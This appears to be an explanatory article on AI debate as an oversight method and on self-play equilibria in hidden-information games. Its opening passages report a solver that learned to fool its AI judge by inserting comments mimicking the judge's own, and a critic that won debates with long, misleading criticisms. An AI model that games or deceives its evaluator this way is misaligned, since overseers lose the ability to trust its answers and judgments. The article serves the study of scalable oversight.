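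Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting comments that looked like the judge's own. Its accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training that checked answers against the correct ones reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that result and the peak without a critic.

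Kenton and colleagues also looked for cycling. A steady win rate could hide simultaneous changes in both players, so they had each version of the solver face critics from slightly earlier and later in training. The solver seemed to stop improving about 40% of the way through training, and the critic somewhat earlier, with no clear sign of cycles. This is better evidence for a local equilibrium than steady rewards alone. But the test used only opponents produced during training, so a very different critic might still have beaten the solver.

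In early experiments without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing long criticisms that misled the judge. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. A debate game can therefore reward dishonesty if the judge can be exploited, and better optimization may then make the outcome worse.

Other recent results also show that the benefit of debate depends heavily on the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) found that reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% on unfamiliar questions about science and technology. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setup, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall was not statistically significant at the 5% level. *Debate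 Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of accepting them.

### Self-play in games with hidden information

Nobody can compute how far these debaters are from a global equilibrium, but this is possible in smaller games. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2026), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, compared seven learning algorithms on five zero-sum games:

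| Game | Possible states | Decision points | Value to the first player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's dice, two five-sided dice each | 236 million | 15.7 million | 0.018 |
| Dark Hex, 3 by 3 | 19.1 billion | 6.1 million | 1 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex, 3 by 3 | 29.3 billion | 27.3 million | 0.384 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 19.9 billion | 6.0 million | 0.667 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 27.1 billion | 23.3 million | 0.550 |

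In the Hex and tic-tac-toe games, players cannot see each other's moves. A player who tries an occupied cell has to choose again or, in the abrupt versions, loses the turn.

The measure was exploitability, the average amount a perfect opponent would win by playing half the games in each role. It is zero at a Nash equilibrium. If it is e, neither player can gain more than 2e by changing strategy.

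Three of the algorithms were generic policy gradient methods, which adjust a network to make successful actions more likely. Many researchers had believed that such methods fail in games with hidden information because the players' strategies cycle. Three others adapted methods with known convergence guarantees to neural networks: counterfactual regret minimization, double oracle, and fictitious play, in which players repeatedly learn a best reply to the opponent's average past strategy. The seventh, R-NaD, was a more specialized policy gradient method.

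Rudolph and colleagues first tried 50 settings of each algorithm on every game, with three runs per setting. They then gave the best five settings for each game ten new runs. In total, the 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each took over 345,000 processor hours. None of the specialized algorithms outperformed the generic ones. R-NaD and the fictitious play method matched or came close to them in a few cases, but the version of counterfactual regret minimization was uncompetitive in every game.

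The results warrant caution because four of the five games are similar and the study included only one version of each older method. The authors also expected the generic methods to do well, although they documented all their tuning and released their code. More training might change the ranking, since early tests suggested that every algorithm would keep improving after 10 million steps.

The generic methods have more in common with no-regret algorithms than their name suggests. One of them, magnetic mirror descent, chooses the policy that maximizes

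expected payoff − α × (distance from a fixed policy) − (1/η) × (distance from the current policy),

where the distance is a standard measure called KL divergence. If α = 0 and the policy is a table of probabilities, the solution multiplies the probability of each action by exp(η × its payoff) and rescales. This is multiplicative weights. The middle term pulls the players toward a fixed policy, such as choosing all actions equally often, which can stop them from cycling. A network approximates the table, so the method can be used in games that are too large to list.

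### What worst-case hardness predicts

These results are consistent with the hardness theorems. The five games have a structure that counterfactual regret minimization can use, and it solves them very accurately when it keeps a table of every decision point. One version reached an exploitability of 0.0004 in phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.001 in abrupt Dark Hex after 512 iterations. In a separate check, Rudolph and colleagues estimated exploitabilities of about 0.14 and 0.20 for magnetic mirror descent in the same two games. An exploitability of 0.14 means a perfect opponent would win 57% of games if there were no draws. The PPAD-hardness results for independent players with many variables apply only at much higher accuracy than this.

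Unless some widely believed assumptions are false, worst-case hardness results imply that no efficient method is guaranteed to work on every large game. They do not show which games will be difficult or which of two algorithms will do better on a given game. Good results in phantom tic-tac-toe are therefore some evidence about similar games but very little about debate, so developers have to test each new kind of game separately.

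Such tests are much harder for debate. In the five games, a computer can calculate exploitability exactly in about 30 to 90 seconds by working through every decision point. Debate has 2¹⁷⁰⁰ possible statements, too many to work through, so the best one can do is train an attacker. Buhl and colleagues suggest a test of this kind, in which one debater, the attacker, keeps training while the other stays fixed. If the attacker starts winning, the debaters were not at an equilibrium. If it does not, there may be no weakness to find, or the attacker's training may have got stuck.
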